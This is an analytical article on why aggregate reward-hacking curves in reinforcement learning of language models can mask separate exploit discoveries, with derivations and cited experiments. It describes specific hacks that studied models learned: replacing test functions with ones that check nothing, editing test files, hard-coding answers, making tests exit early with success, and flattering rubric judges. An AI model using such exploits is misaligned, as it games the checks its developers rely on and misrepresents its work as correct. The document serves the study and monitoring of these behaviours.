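# Why aggregate hacking-rate curves can hide discrete exploit discoveries

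## What a hacking-rate curve measures

A hacking-rate curve plots the share of attempts in which a language model cheats to earn its reward against the number of training steps. Developers draw these curves for models trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the kinds of attempts that scored well more likely. A dozen separate tricks, each picked up at a different point in the run, can produce a curve that climbs smoothly from zero to 60% and looks like one habit growing steadily stronger.

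### Training on automatically graded tasks

Each task begins with a prompt, such as a programming problem and the name of the function the model has to write. The model responds with a rollout, which is one complete attempt at the task. A program then runs the submitted code against a set of tests and computes a numerical reward. In *SimHack*, a study of when cheating takes over a training run, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained two small Qwen3 models this way on LeetCode problems. An attempt earned half a point if its code compiled and three more if it passed the tests. A training step uses a batch of rollouts to update the model's weights once. These weights are the numbers that determine its behaviour. The default batch in *SimHack* held 256 rollouts, 16 for each of 16 prompts. Developers also save copies of the model during training, called checkpoints, and can test these later,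 often on held-out tasks, which they use only for measurement.

Most of the experiments described below use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a training method that scores each rollout against the others on the same prompt. *DAPO* (2025), a paper on large-scale reinforcement learning, gives the score, called the advantage, as

advantage of a rollout = (its reward − mean reward of its group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

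Suppose four rollouts on one prompt earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the successful rollout gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure gets about −0.6. The update makes the text of the successful rollout more probable and the text of the failures less probable. If all four earn the same reward, the prompt contributes no preference for one rollout over another.

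### Reward hacking and exploits

Tests only approximate what the designers want. Rogero (2026) calls such measures proxies in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Here, passing the tests is a proxy for writing code that works. Reward hacking is earning reward in a way the designers did not intend, without doing the intended task. The early cases Rogero lists include a simulated boat that circled to collect power-ups and never completed its race. An exploit is one specific way of hacking the reward.

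In the main environment of Deng and colleagues, the prompt mentions that a function named run_tests() will check the answer but doesn't include the function's code. The model can solve the problem, but it can also include its own run_tests() in the answer, one that prints a line and checks nothing. The grader will run that version and give even a wrong solution the full reward. The GRPO formula doesn't depend on how a rollout earned its reward, so it reinforces this rollout as strongly as it would have reinforced an honest solution in its place.

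A plot of the reward can't be used to count hacks. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a theoretical paper on training with automatic graders, proves this. For a fixed model, the training record contains the grader's verdicts but no independent information about correctness, so it has the same distribution whether every accepted answer is correct or some are hacks. Any monitor that uses only this record therefore raises the alarm equally often whether or not there are hacks. Counting hacks requires a second source of information, such as a stricter grader or a person who reads the code.

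*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan et al., 2026) introduces an environment where the second source is easy to obtain. The task is an arithmetic puzzle: combine the given numbers into an expression that equals a target. The model receives one file that states the puzzle and another that tests the answer, and it can edit both. The training reward depends on whether the test passes, plus a small reward for formatting. The researchers separately check the expression against the original puzzle, out of the model's sight. They count a rollout as a hack if it passes the test but fails this check.

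### The aggregate rate as a weighted sum

The aggregate hacking rate, H(t), is the share of all rollouts at training step t that hack, whatever the exploit or task. Deng and colleagues track this quantity at every step, and date the "onset" of hacking to the first step at which it reaches 50%. To see what goes into it, number the exploits k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and write

H(t) = Σₖ wₖ(t) · fₖ(t)

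Here wₖ(t) is the share of the step's rollouts in which exploit k is possible. The per-exploit rate, fₖ(t), is the share of those rollouts in which the model uses it. Take a batch of 256 rollouts. Exploit 1 is possible in 32 of them and the model uses it in 16, so w₁ = 1/8 and f₁ = 1/2. Exploit 2 is possible in 64 others and the model uses it in 16 of those, so w₂ = 1/4 and f₂ = 1/4. The sum is w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ = 1/16 + 1/16 = 1/8, which matches the 32 hacks in 256 rollouts.

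The per-exploit rates describe the model, while the weights depend on which tasks the developer happened to serve at that step. If a batch holds twice the usual number of tasks with a certain hole in them, H(t) goes up even though the model hasn't changed since the previous step.

The formula as used here assumes that each rollout offers at most one exploit. Some environments guarantee this by design. For example, EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, generated 1,200 coding problems covering 26 kinds of exploit, assigned one kind to each problem, and graded each problem with a checker vulnerable only to that kind. (The group then trained its model to imitate example exploits through supervised fine-tuning, so its data don't show how fast reinforcement learning would have found them.) The assumption fails in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu,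 Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026), where every task allows three ways of fooling the test software and one submission can use several. It also fails for one of the models of Khalifa and colleagues, whose hacks all changed the puzzle's target number, while about 7% of them altered the input numbers as well. In these cases, adding the separate rates counts some rollouts more than once, so the sum exceeds H(t).

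The sum is correct as long as no rollout uses more than one exploit. The stronger assumption, that only one exploit is available in each rollout, makes each fₖ easier to interpret. When two exploits are available on the same task, a rollout that uses one doesn't use the other, so the rate of one can fall just because the rate of the other has risen.

Adding up the terms throws away most of what they contain. Suppose there are ten exploits and each is possible in its own tenth of the rollouts. Two models can then both show an aggregate rate of 10%:

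| | Possible in (wₖ) | Model A uses it (fₖ) | Adds to A's total | Model B uses it (fₖ) | Adds to B's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit 1 | 10% | 100% | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Exploits 2 to 10, each | 10% | 0% | 0% | 10% | 1% |
| Aggregate rate H | | | **10%** | | **10%** |

Model A hacks only with exploit 1, which it uses whenever it can. Model B hacks 10% of the time on every task. If the developer deletes the tasks that contain exploit 1, model A's hacking rate drops to zero, while model B's stays at 10%.

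Real models can differ in this way too. Khalifa and colleagues broke down the hacks of two trained Qwen2.5 models by type. The larger one, which had first imitated a set of solutions that included a few hacks, hacked in 96.3% of attempts when it always chose its most probable next word, and every one of those hacks tampered with the test file. The smaller one, trained only with reinforcement learning, hacked in 60.7% of attempts. It never tampered with the test file and instead changed the puzzle's target to a number it could reach. The two hacking rates don't show that the models had no exploit in common. Hu and colleagues, who report a separate rate for each mechanism, likewise found that the most common mechanism varied between models under the same training setup. Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B mostly ended the test program early with a success signal, while Qwen2.5-Coder-14B mostly added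 a configuration file that turned failed tests into passes.

### Attempted hacks, successful hacks and missed hacks

A hacking rate also depends on what researchers count as a hack. The definition above covers only successful hacks, since a failed hack earns no reward, but many researchers also count attempts. This choice can change the curve's shape as well as its height.

In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) let two small models rewrite the function that tested their code. A large fraction of rollouts tried to do so from the first step, but most of these attempts failed because the models wrote replacement tests that their own solutions could not pass. Between roughly steps 10 and 25, the models went back to trying to solve the problems. They then returned to rewriting the tests, this time with print statements that could not fail, and successful hacking became dominant. A curve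 of attempted hacks from this run would start high, fall and rise again, while a curve of successful hacks would stay low for about 25 steps and then rise sharply. An analyst who saw only the second curve would conclude that hacking began around step 25, although the models had been trying since the first step.

Deng and colleagues count attempts to hack. In the run_tests() environment, they flag a rollout if the test function the model wrote passes a wrong solution. They also flag it if the function is harmful, meaning that it accepts a placeholder that returns 0, rejects a known correct solution, or is strictly weaker than the real tests. They apply this second rule even when the model's code is correct, because they consider the intent to hack visible. Hu and colleagues use a stricter rule. They confirm a hack only when a scan finds one of the three known mechanisms in the submission,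 and the submission passes the ordinary grader but fails a second grader on which those mechanisms do not work. If a model added needless tampering to a correct solution, the first group's hacking rate would rise but the second group's would not. Both rules are valid, but the percentages they produce are not comparable.

The unit of counting matters as well. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) the model plays several text games in a row, and the whole series counts as hacked if a hack occurs in any one game. If a model hacked each game independently with probability 10%, a series of ten games would show a hacking rate of 65%. (The independence is only for the arithmetic; the paper chose to measure whole series because hacking often emerges after the model has accumulated some context.)

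The detector also misses hacks it has no category for. Hu and colleagues found that some of their Qwen models hard-coded the expected answers to particular tests, which is not one of the three mechanisms the scan looks for. The strict grader runs the same test inputs, so it misses these hacks too, and the rollouts appear in the data as genuine passes. EleutherAI notes more generally that a model can find exploits nobody is monitoring. In terms of the formula, a curve of detected hacks includes only the terms for exploits in the detector's categories, so a new exploit outside them adds nothing to the curve, however often the model uses it.

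Detectors can also count honest work as hacking. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* measured hacking as the gap between the scores from an exploitable grader and a secure one. Many of the "hacks" in the training run it plotted were honest solutions with bugs, which the exploitable grader accepted because it had too few tests. Deng and colleagues guard against this in a second environment, where the exploit is to hard-code the answers to examples shown in the prompt. They flag a rollout only if it passes every visible example and fails all the remaining tests, and they label partly correct algorithms "other". This keeps buggy honest work out of the count, but it misses a hard-coded answer that happens to pass even one of the remaining tests.

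### Two readings of a smooth rise

Suppose the detector is good, the definition is settled, and H(t) climbs steadily from 10% to 20%. With the ten exploits in the table, the model may have gradually gone from using each exploit a tenth of the time to using each a fifth of the time. It may instead have discovered exploits separately, already using one at every opportunity and then finding a second, whose rate went from near zero to 100% during the climb. If the second exploit's rate rose over a short period, the curve shows a visible step. But with fifty exploits of unequal weight, each discovery adds only a point or two, and the steps become hard to tell from noise. Gradual change and separate discoveries can also occur together. H(t) alone can't distinguish these cases, because many combinations of per-exploit rates give the same total at every t.

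If change is gradual everywhere, the aggregate hacking rate gives fair warning. A developer can set an alarm at 5%, check almost any sample of tasks, and expect next week's rate to be close to this week's. If change comes through discoveries, the model can start using an exploit at every opportunity without setting off the alarm, because an exploit that is possible in 1% of rollouts adds only one percentage point to the total. The developer would need a separate alarm on each fₖ, and would still have none for exploits not yet on the list.

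The remedy also differs between the two models in the table. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote in September 2026 that monitoring and reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance, and that it had renewed its efforts to fix and remove training environments that encourage misaligned behaviour. Repairing environments one by one works well against model A, since a single repair ends its hacking. Progress against model B is slower because, even after nine of ten repairs, it still cheats a tenth of the time wherever an exploit remains.

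If the hacking rate rises across all exploits at once, that suggests something general has changed in the model, and it will probably cheat at a similar rate on tasks nobody has looked at. A rise made up of separate discoveries suggests instead that the model has learned a list of tricks, each tied to the tasks where it works. This may be more reassuring, but a model that has found nine exploits may also be quicker to find the tenth.

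## How one exploit goes from rare to dominant

An exploit's rate can't start to climb until the model has produced the exploit at least once in a rollout that training rewards and uses to update the weights. After this wait comes a ramp, during which each rewarded hack makes the next one more likely. The wait and the ramp can differ enormously in length and depend on different factors, so it helps to work them out separately.

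### The wait for a first rewarded hack

Under GRPO, a prompt on which every rollout fails doesn't change the weights, even if the model would have hacked on its very next attempt. Suppose the model uses an exploit with probability p in each rollout, independently of the others. The chance that n rollouts include at least one use is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The run_tests() loophole lets the model supply its own test function. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen3-4B hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its answers. With 256 rollouts per step, the formula gives a 21% chance that a step contains a hack, so one should turn up about every five steps. If an exploit's starting rate is one in a million, a hack turns up about once in 3,900 steps, and a run of 200 steps has about a 5% chance of containing one. Such an exploit could easily appear early in one run and never appear in another with identical settings.

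Phan, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization*, turn this into a bound on learning time. They consider one prompt with exactly two possible responses, of which only one earns a reward. Each visit to the prompt draws b responses, and the model doesn't change until a visit produces at least one of each kind. If the rewarded response starts with probability p₀, the chance of such a mixed group is 1 − (1 − p₀)ᵇ − p₀ᵇ, which is never more than b·p₀. The expected number of visits before the model reaches any higher target rate is therefore at least

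1 / (b·p₀)

The bound doubles if the exploit is half as common, and halves if the number of responses doubles (Deng and colleagues found that more rollouts per prompt can make hacking start earlier). The paper proves the bound for correct answers to hard problems, but the proof depends only on which response earns the reward, so it also covers hacks. With 16 responses per visit and a starting rate of 0.09%, the bound is about 69 visits. A step that samples 16 prompts makes 16 visits at once, so the bound falls to a little over four steps, provided the exploit is equally likely on every prompt and learning it on one prompt carries over to the rest.

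Phan and colleagues also ran a simulation in which training ended before the model found the rare solution. Apart from blind guessing, which training soon suppressed, the only way to solve a hard problem was to make four difficult decisions correctly in one response. The untrained model got each decision right one time in 16, so it got all four right about once in 65,000 attempts. After three passes over the problems, with four responses to each, the model trained with ordinary GRPO solved 99.1% of the easy test problems and none of the hard ones. An exploit that takes several coordinated actions could be very rare for the same reason, even if no single action is.

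The bound treats p₀ as fixed until the first mixed group. That is correct for a single prompt with two responses, but in a real run other rollouts change the weights at every step, so the exploit's probability drifts before that group appears. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, analyse a case in which it drifts down because several different responses earn the same reward and training favours those that are already common. They conclude that a response can't recover once its probability falls far below 1/K, where K is the number of rollouts per prompt. Most groups then don't contain it, and every update that raises the probability of the other responses lowers its own.

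That is too strong for an exploit that earns reward when the other rollouts fail, because a single sample that uses it then gets a large advantage. In a group of 16 with one hack and no honest solutions, the hack's advantage is about 3.9. If eight of the other rollouts solve the problem honestly, the hack's advantage drops to about 0.9, and each honest solution gets the same advantage. A rare exploit should therefore be most likely to spread on tasks the model can't otherwise solve.

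### The ramp

To see how the rate grows after discovery, suppose the model can do only two things on a task: use the exploit, with probability p, or do something else, with probability 1 − p. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive a growth equation from the GRPO update and interpret the result as a kind of natural selection. The simplest version of that idea is the replicator equation of evolutionary theory. In this equation a type grows in proportion to its current share and to how far its fitness exceeds the average. If the exploit has fitness F and everything else has fitness G, the average is pF + (1 − p)G. The exploit exceeds this by (1 − p)(F − G), so its rate changes at the speed

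dp/dt = c·p(1 − p), with c = F − G

Growth is slow when p is near zero because few rollouts contain the exploit. It is fastest when p is one half, then slows as p approaches one because there is little other behavior left to displace.

Reinforcement learning doesn't adjust p directly, though. It adjusts weights, and in the two-response model these boil down to a single number, the log-odds z = ln(p/(1 − p)). A hack occurs with probability p and pushes z up by (1 − p) times its advantage. Any other rollout occurs with probability 1 − p and pushes z by −p times its own advantage. The expected push is therefore p(1 − p) times the gap between the two average advantages. A small change in z then changes p by p(1 − p) times as much, so the factor enters twice:

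dp/dt = c·[p(1 − p)]² × (advantage gap)

Plain policy gradient, which skips the division by the standard deviation, has a constant gap of 1 if hacks earn 1 and everything else earns 0. This leaves [p(1 − p)]². GRPO divides the rewards by their standard deviation, which is √(p(1 − p)), and the exponent falls from 2 to 3/2. (Rad and colleagues write p for the share of bad answers, which shrinks when the grader works. Here the exploit takes the place of the rewarded answer, so the sign flips.)

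All three versions are slow near zero and fastest at one half, but they differ greatly in how long a rare exploit takes to start spreading quickly. The times below come from integrating each equation. The last two columns don't depend on c.

| Growth law | Time from a small p₀ to 50% | Slowdown if p₀ is 0.01% and not 1% | Time from 0.1% to 10%, divided by time from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| c·p(1 − p), replicator | about ln(1/p₀) / c | 2 times | 1.1 |
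| c·[p(1 − p)]^(3/2), standardised advantages | about 2 / (c√p₀) | 10 times | 5.4 |
| c·[p(1 − p)]², plain policy gradient | about 1 / (c·p₀) | 93 times | 38 |

Under the second law, an exploit that starts at 0.1% takes more than five times as long to reach 10% as it then takes to go from 10% to 90%. On an ordinary plot, this looks like a long flat stretch followed by a jump.

GRPO starts faster than plain policy gradient because it gives rare successes extra weight. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, derives the weight as √((1 − p)/p), which is 1 at a success rate of one half and about 33 at 0.09%. In practice the weight is limited because the algorithm estimates p from the group itself. A single hack among 16 rollouts counts as a rate of 1/16 and gets a weight of √15, or about 3.9, however rare the exploit is. For exploits much rarer than one per group,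 growth therefore follows the last row of the table, where time is proportional to 1/p₀, which agrees with the bound of Phan and colleagues. If p₀ is exactly zero, the rate stays at zero under all three equations.

### Planted words

*Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) provides the cleanest test of these curves. Prime Intellect trained Llama 3.2 1B for 100 steps with a batch size of 128 and rewarded it for using a particular word. The prompt never mentioned the word, so any increase in its use had to come from the reward. In one series, the model wrote a story about an ancient forest, and each run rewarded a different word. "Whisper" was already in 84% of stories at the start. The other five words started lower. The table compares the number of steps each took to reach 50% of stories with the predictions of the three growth laws, each scaled to match the 11 steps for "forgotten".

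| Rewarded word | Starting rate | Steps to 50% | Replicator | Standardised | Plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 18 | 27 | 47 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 24 | 51 | 147 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 | 26 | 62 | 218 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | over 100 (47.7% at step 100) | 29 | 88 | 431 |

The replicator law predicts that the rare words spread much faster than they did, and the plain law predicts that they spread much slower. The standardised law is roughly right, but the fit is weak evidence for it. The starting rates all match whole-number counts out of 640 stories. If they were measured on 640 stories, the rate for "Tuesday" comes from a single story and the rate for "copper" from two. The equations also ignore the rest of the reward and the details of the optimiser.

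Prime Intellect says the relationship between rarity and speed flattens below 1%. That fits "ocean" and "copper" but not "Tuesday", which started at half the rate of "copper" and took more than twice as long. The company attributes the delay at low rates to an early search phase. If search means only waiting for a first sample, it can't account for much of the delay, because at 0.16% a batch of 128 contains the word about once every five or six steps. Most of the 100 steps must have gone into slow growth from a very low level.

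The company's headline finding is that there is "no rarity floor" and that rare hacks are only slow. Its data support this down to a rate of about one in 640, but provide little evidence about much rarer exploits. At a rate of one in a million, a batch of 128 would need about 7,800 steps on average to produce a first example, so a run of fixed length has a rarity floor in practice.

Another series of runs rewarded the word "silver" in short texts written under strict formatting rules. The hacking rate stayed near zero at first, then rose to about 50% over roughly 20 steps. In every run where hacking emerged, the variance of the hidden reward within groups peaked within two steps of the point where the rate passed 50% for good. Prime Intellect presents this as the mechanism behind the rise. However, the variance of a yes-or-no reward is p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 1/2, so the timing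 also follows from arithmetic. The measurement confirms that the signal is strongest midway through the rise, but it doesn't distinguish between the growth laws.

The size of the effect from the open part of the reward was more surprising. With the same prompts and the same hidden word, the time to 50% ranged from 38 to 77 steps. It was shortest when the model had to satisfy every formatting rule at once to earn any open reward, which it almost never managed, and longest when it could earn partial credit on seven rules and keep improving. In the equations, c depends on what else in the reward varies between rollouts, so it isn't a fixed property of the exploit. This may partly explain why Deng and colleagues found that a higher starting rate of hacking doesn't always bring an earlier onset.

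### The run_tests() loophole

The run_tests() loophole is less artificial than a planted word, which any story can include, and closer to a mistake a developer might make. Qwen3-4B trained with the loophole for 200 steps, with 16 rollouts for each of 16 prompts, and learned to exploit it in about 80 to 100 steps. On the evaluation problems, models trained with the loophole hacked about 79% of the time. In another 14% of answers, they wrote a correct solution but still supplied their own test function. Models trained on the same problems without the loophole hacked about 0% of the time.

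At the starting rate of 0.09%, the model should have made its first attempt around step 5 and about 18 by step 80, even if the rate had not changed. Some of these would have failed, since the 0.09% includes unsuccessful attempts. So the model probably discovered the exploit dozens of steps before hacking became visible on a plot.

The researchers also tried to suppress the hacking with monitors that penalised or discarded suspicious rollouts, and varied the monitors' accuracy. Most of these runs ended with hacking either fully suppressed or breaking out to 40–60%. Few ended in between, as one would expect if the exploit either spreads or doesn't.

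### Planted judge biases

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied longer runs and less mechanical exploits. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO to follow instructions (the VerInstruct dataset) or answer medical questions (HealthBench). A language model judge scored each response against a list of criteria. A second judge added half a point whenever it detected a planted feature: certain words, a friendly closing tone, praise of the response itself, or a rigid format. The researchers tracked the two scores separately to see when the bonus began to drive the total.

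They define onset as the first step at which two smoothed quantities both exceed their thresholds: the average gap between the total score and the clean score, and the share of high-scoring responses that contain the feature. Because any choice of thresholds is somewhat arbitrary, they tried 12 combinations, with gaps from 0.08 to 0.12 and shares from 15% to 30%. They report the most common onset step, with the full range as an interval.

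| Planted feature and dataset | Onset (step) | Interval | Odds ratio in first 60 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone, HealthBench | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| Words, HealthBench | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| Words, VerInstruct | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| Format, VerInstruct | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| Self-praise, HealthBench | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| Self-praise, VerInstruct | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |

The two remaining settings, tone on VerInstruct and format on HealthBench, never produced hacking. Wang and colleagues suspect the features were too rare there for the model to find before the runs ended, but they haven't tested this with longer runs.

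The odds ratio in the last column is relevant to the drift before take-off. It compares how often the feature appears in responses that did the real task well with how often it appears in those that did it badly. When the ratio is below 1, the feature is more common in bad responses, so ordinary training on the task discourages it. Self-praise had the lowest ratios and the latest onsets. With only six runs, this is suggestive at best, but it fits the idea that other learning can make an exploit rarer or more common before the exploit's own reward becomes the main influence.

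Once hacking began, it usually spread quickly. In every run except the one with the format bonus, use of the feature rose by at least 40% over the next 100 steps. With the word bonus on HealthBench, the feature reached 20% prevalence at step 93, 40% at step 103 and 60% at step 111. With double the bonus, it reached 20% earlier, at step 80, but still took another 20 steps to reach 60%.

Unlike the other bonuses, the format bonus took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30%, whatever its size. When simply asked for each feature, Qwen3-4B produced the required format 66% of the time and the others at least 95% of the time. The two-response model assumes that the language model can already carry out the exploit and only has to choose it more often. If it must also learn how, the ramp can be much longer.

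### In what sense a take-off is discrete

One objection is that the jump is an artefact of the vertical axis. This is correct under the replicator equation, where the log-odds rise by the same amount at every step. Going from 0.1% to 1% takes as long as going from 50% to 91%, but only the second looks dramatic on a percentage plot. With standardised advantages, the log-odds speed up, moving about 16 times faster at 50% than at 0.1%, but the change is still smooth.

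There is also evidence that the model changes gradually while its hacking rate is still low. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) tracks a probe-based score for how far a model has adopted the flawed reward as its aim. It reports that, averaged over runs, this score crossed its threshold near step 124, about 40 steps before the hacking rate reached a sustained 25%. Even among checkpoints with little hacking, a higher score predicted more hacking later.

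Wang and colleagues call the emergence of hacking "gradual rather than abrupt" and say this is why they report intervals. Their results are more mixed. Four of the six intervals are at most 14 steps wide, and they write in the appendix that the three HealthBench runs had sharper transitions. The two wider intervals are for the format bonus and the VerInstruct word bonus, where some of the rewarded words appeared before their use became stable.

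"Discrete" can mean that each exploit needs its own sampling event. The smooth equations describe averages over many rollouts, but at a rate of 0.09%, about four steps in five contain no hack. An exploit's own reward can't strengthen it until a rewarded example is sampled, and for a sufficiently rare exploit that may never happen. "Discrete" can also mean that the ramp is short compared with the run, such as 20 steps out of 100, or 18 steps after a wait of 90. It can't mean a break in the weights or a rate that jumps from 0% to 100% in one update.

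An exploit can meet one condition and fail the other. The word "forgotten" was in one story out of 13 from the start, so the model didn't have to discover it, yet it reached 50% in 11 steps. The format bonus took hundreds of steps to spread, and a plot of its own rate would look like a slow drift.

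## How many separate jumps add up to a smooth rise

A ramp of 20 steps is short in a run of several hundred, but it may not be visible in a plot of the aggregate hacking rate. Whether it is visible depends mainly on the spacing between ramps relative to their length.

### Adding up the ramps

The slope of the aggregate curve is the sum of the slopes of the individual exploits' ramps. Each ramp's slope is a hump that is highest at the exploit's onset and fades to zero on both sides. In the calculations below, onset means the step at which the model uses the exploit in 50% of the rollouts that allow it. The hump is taller for exploits that are possible in more rollouts. Adding the humps together in this way is called convolution. An out-of-focus camera does the same to points of light, spreading each one into a spot of the same shape, so the spots merge where the points are dense.

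In symbols, let F be the shape of one ramp, centred on zero and rising from 0 to 1. An exploit with onset τₖ follows F(t − τₖ). If the weights wₖ stay fixed during the run, the aggregate rate is

H(t) = Σₖ wₖ · F(t − τₖ)

and its slope is

dH/dt = Σₖ wₖ · g(t − τₖ)

where g is the slope of F. With many exploits, the onset-time distribution ρ(τ) can replace the list of onsets. It gives the total weight of the exploits that take off per step around step τ. The sum becomes an integral:

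dH/dt = ∫ ρ(τ) · g(t − τ) dτ

So the slope of the aggregate curve is the onset-time distribution convolved with g, the slope of one ramp. The area under g is 1, so the convolution spreads each exploit's contribution over time without changing its size.

There is some basis for assuming that the ramps share a shape. In all three growth laws for a single exploit, the speed depends only on the exploit's current rate and a constant c. Two exploits with the same c therefore follow the same curve, with the rarer one starting further back on it. A long wait for the first rewarded sample delays the curve further without changing its shape. If the ramps vary in steepness but steepness is unrelated to onset, the formula still holds on average, with the average hump in place of g. It fails if late exploits tend to have slower ramps, which could happen if they are also harder to carry out.

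### Ten exploits, one after another

Suppose there are ten exploits, each possible in its own tenth of the rollouts, and each follows a logistic ramp with a rate of 0.2 per step:

f(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.2·(t − τ)))

This is the replicator equation's solution for c = 0.2. The exploit takes about 20 steps to go from 2% to 50%, and 22 to go from 10% to 90%. The planted word "silver" spread at a similar pace in Prime Intellect's runs. At its onset, the exploit's own rate climbs by 5 percentage points per step, which adds 0.5 points per step to the aggregate.

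If the onsets are 20 steps apart and each exploit adds 10 points in total, the aggregate climbs by 0.5 points per step on average. At each onset, the exploit that is starting contributes 0.50 and its neighbours together add about 0.07, for a total of 0.57. Halfway between two onsets, the exploit that is levelling off and the one that is beginning to rise contribute 0.21 each, and the others bring the total to 0.43. Except at the two ends of the rise, the slope stays within about 14% of its mean.

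With onsets 40 steps apart, the mean slope is 0.25. The slope is still 0.50 at an onset but falls to 0.07 halfway between onsets. It ranges from about 0.3 to 2 times its mean, so the curve looks like a staircase.

| Steps between onsets | Mean slope (points per step) | Lowest and highest slope | Largest departure from a straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 to 1.00 | less than 0.01 points |
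| 20 | 0.50 | 0.43 to 0.57 | 0.2 points |
| 30 | 0.33 | 0.18 to 0.51 | 0.8 points |
| 40 | 0.25 | 0.07 to 0.50 | 1.4 points |
| 60 | 0.17 | 0.01 to 0.50 | 2.2 points |

The last column shows how closely the aggregate curve follows a straight line. With 20-step spacing, the curve never departs from the line by more than about a fifth of a percentage point, even though each of the ten exploits goes from almost unused to almost universal. Even the 40-step staircase departs from it by only 1.4 points. These curves are exact, with no sampling noise.

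What matters is the spacing d multiplied by the ramp rate r, or equivalently the spacing measured in ramp widths. For evenly spaced logistic ramps of equal weight, the slope is approximately

mean slope × [1 + A·cos(2πt/d)], with A = 2x / sinh(x) and x = 2π² / (r·d)

where t counts from any onset. For r = 0.2 and d = 20, x is 4.9 and A is 0.14. Because sinh grows exponentially, the ripple disappears quickly as the onsets move closer together: halving the spacing from 20 steps to 10 cuts it from 14% to 0.2%. As a rule of thumb, evenly spaced discoveries blend into a smooth rise when they are closer together than the time one ramp takes to go from 10% to 90%, and are plainly separate at twice that distance. Slower ramps hide at wider spacings. The planted words on HealthBench, for example, spread at a logistic rate of about 0.1 once hacking had begun. At that rate, onsets 40 steps apart would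 blend as well as onsets 20 steps apart do here.

Analysts can also infer little about the ramps from the overall width of the rise. Convolving two distributions adds their variances. In the 20-step example, the standard deviation is 57 steps for the onsets and 9 for a single hump, so it is 58 for the aggregate slope. It would have been 57 if every exploit had jumped from 0% to 100% in a single step. An analyst who matched one logistic curve to this spread would estimate a rate of 0.03 per step, less than a sixth of the true value.

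### Uneven onsets

Even spacing hides jumps best. If the ten onsets instead fall at random, independently of one another, within a window of 200 steps, their average spacing is about the same as before. But there is roughly a 76% chance that at least one pair of neighbouring onsets is more than 40 steps apart, so most such runs would contain a plateau at least as clear as those in the 40-step staircase. Elsewhere in a run, two or three exploits might take off at about the same time and look like one large discovery.

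When exploits start at random times, adding more of them smooths the curve only slowly. The slope's standard deviation is √(r·d/6) times its mean, where d is now the average spacing. Over 200 steps, that makes the standard deviation 82% of the mean with ten exploits and 37% with fifty. It would take more than 600 randomly timed exploits to match the smoothness of ten evenly spaced ones. With fifty equal exploits, the curve still speeds up and slows down noticeably, but each discovery adds only two percentage points, so it would be hard to tell from the changes in slope that discoveries caused them.

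Earlier theories of how models improve with more data faced a similar problem. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a model's error as a sum over discrete pieces of knowledge, called quanta. The paper compares this with Marcus Hutter's model, in which a learner acquires a feature the first time it occurs in the training data. If the features follow Zipf's law, under which the nth most common feature is 1/n as frequent as the most common, Hutter's model gives a smooth power law on average but with high variance. The variance is lower if each quantum must occur many times before it counts as learned.

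The same reasoning applies to exploits. If an exploit takes off as soon as the model samples it, the wait varies by about its own average length. If it needs n rewarded uses at a constant rate, the variation shrinks to about 1/√n of the average wait. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) provides measurements of n. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on maths problems, with a language model judge as the only source of reward. The judges sometimes accepted worthless answers, such as a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:". The model almost never gave such answers on its own, so the researchers first fine-tuned it to produce 14 patterns of them at controlled rates. They defined onset as a rise of at least 5 points in a pattern's successful use at two evaluations in a row. Each pattern collected between 234 and 804 rewarded responses before onset. At constant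 rates, chance would shift such onsets by only 4% to 7% of the wait.

Repeated training runs are less regular than that. Deng and colleagues ran each of eight training recipes ten times. They defined onset as the point where the hacking rate reaches 50%, and used five runs of each recipe to predict the median onset of the other five. The average error was about 24%. Each of their environments has one planted loophole, so this error is close to the variation in a single exploit's onset.

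Onsets could still be roughly evenly spaced without anyone arranging it. Lyu and colleagues define a pattern's exposure as its expected number of rewarded uses per step, measured before training. Among the first patterns to take off in their runs, the onset step was close to proportional to 1/exposure. If the same held for ten exploits on separate tasks, exposures in the ratio 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/10 would produce evenly spaced onsets. These proportions follow Zipf's law, which approximately describes word frequencies. Whether it also describes the exposures of exploits is an open question.

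### When a jump stays visible

An exploit with weight w and ramp rate r adds at most w·r/4 to the slope. To stand out, it must add much more than the other exploits are adding at the time. In a version of the 20-step example where one exploit is possible in half of the rollouts and the other nine share the rest equally, the aggregate climbs by about 0.28 points per step for most of the run, but by 2.5 points per step when the large exploit ramps up. More small exploits would make the rest of the curve smoother without hiding this jump.

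In the extreme case, one exploit works on every problem in its environment, as the run_tests() loophole does. Its weight is then 1, and the aggregate curve is the exploit's own ramp.

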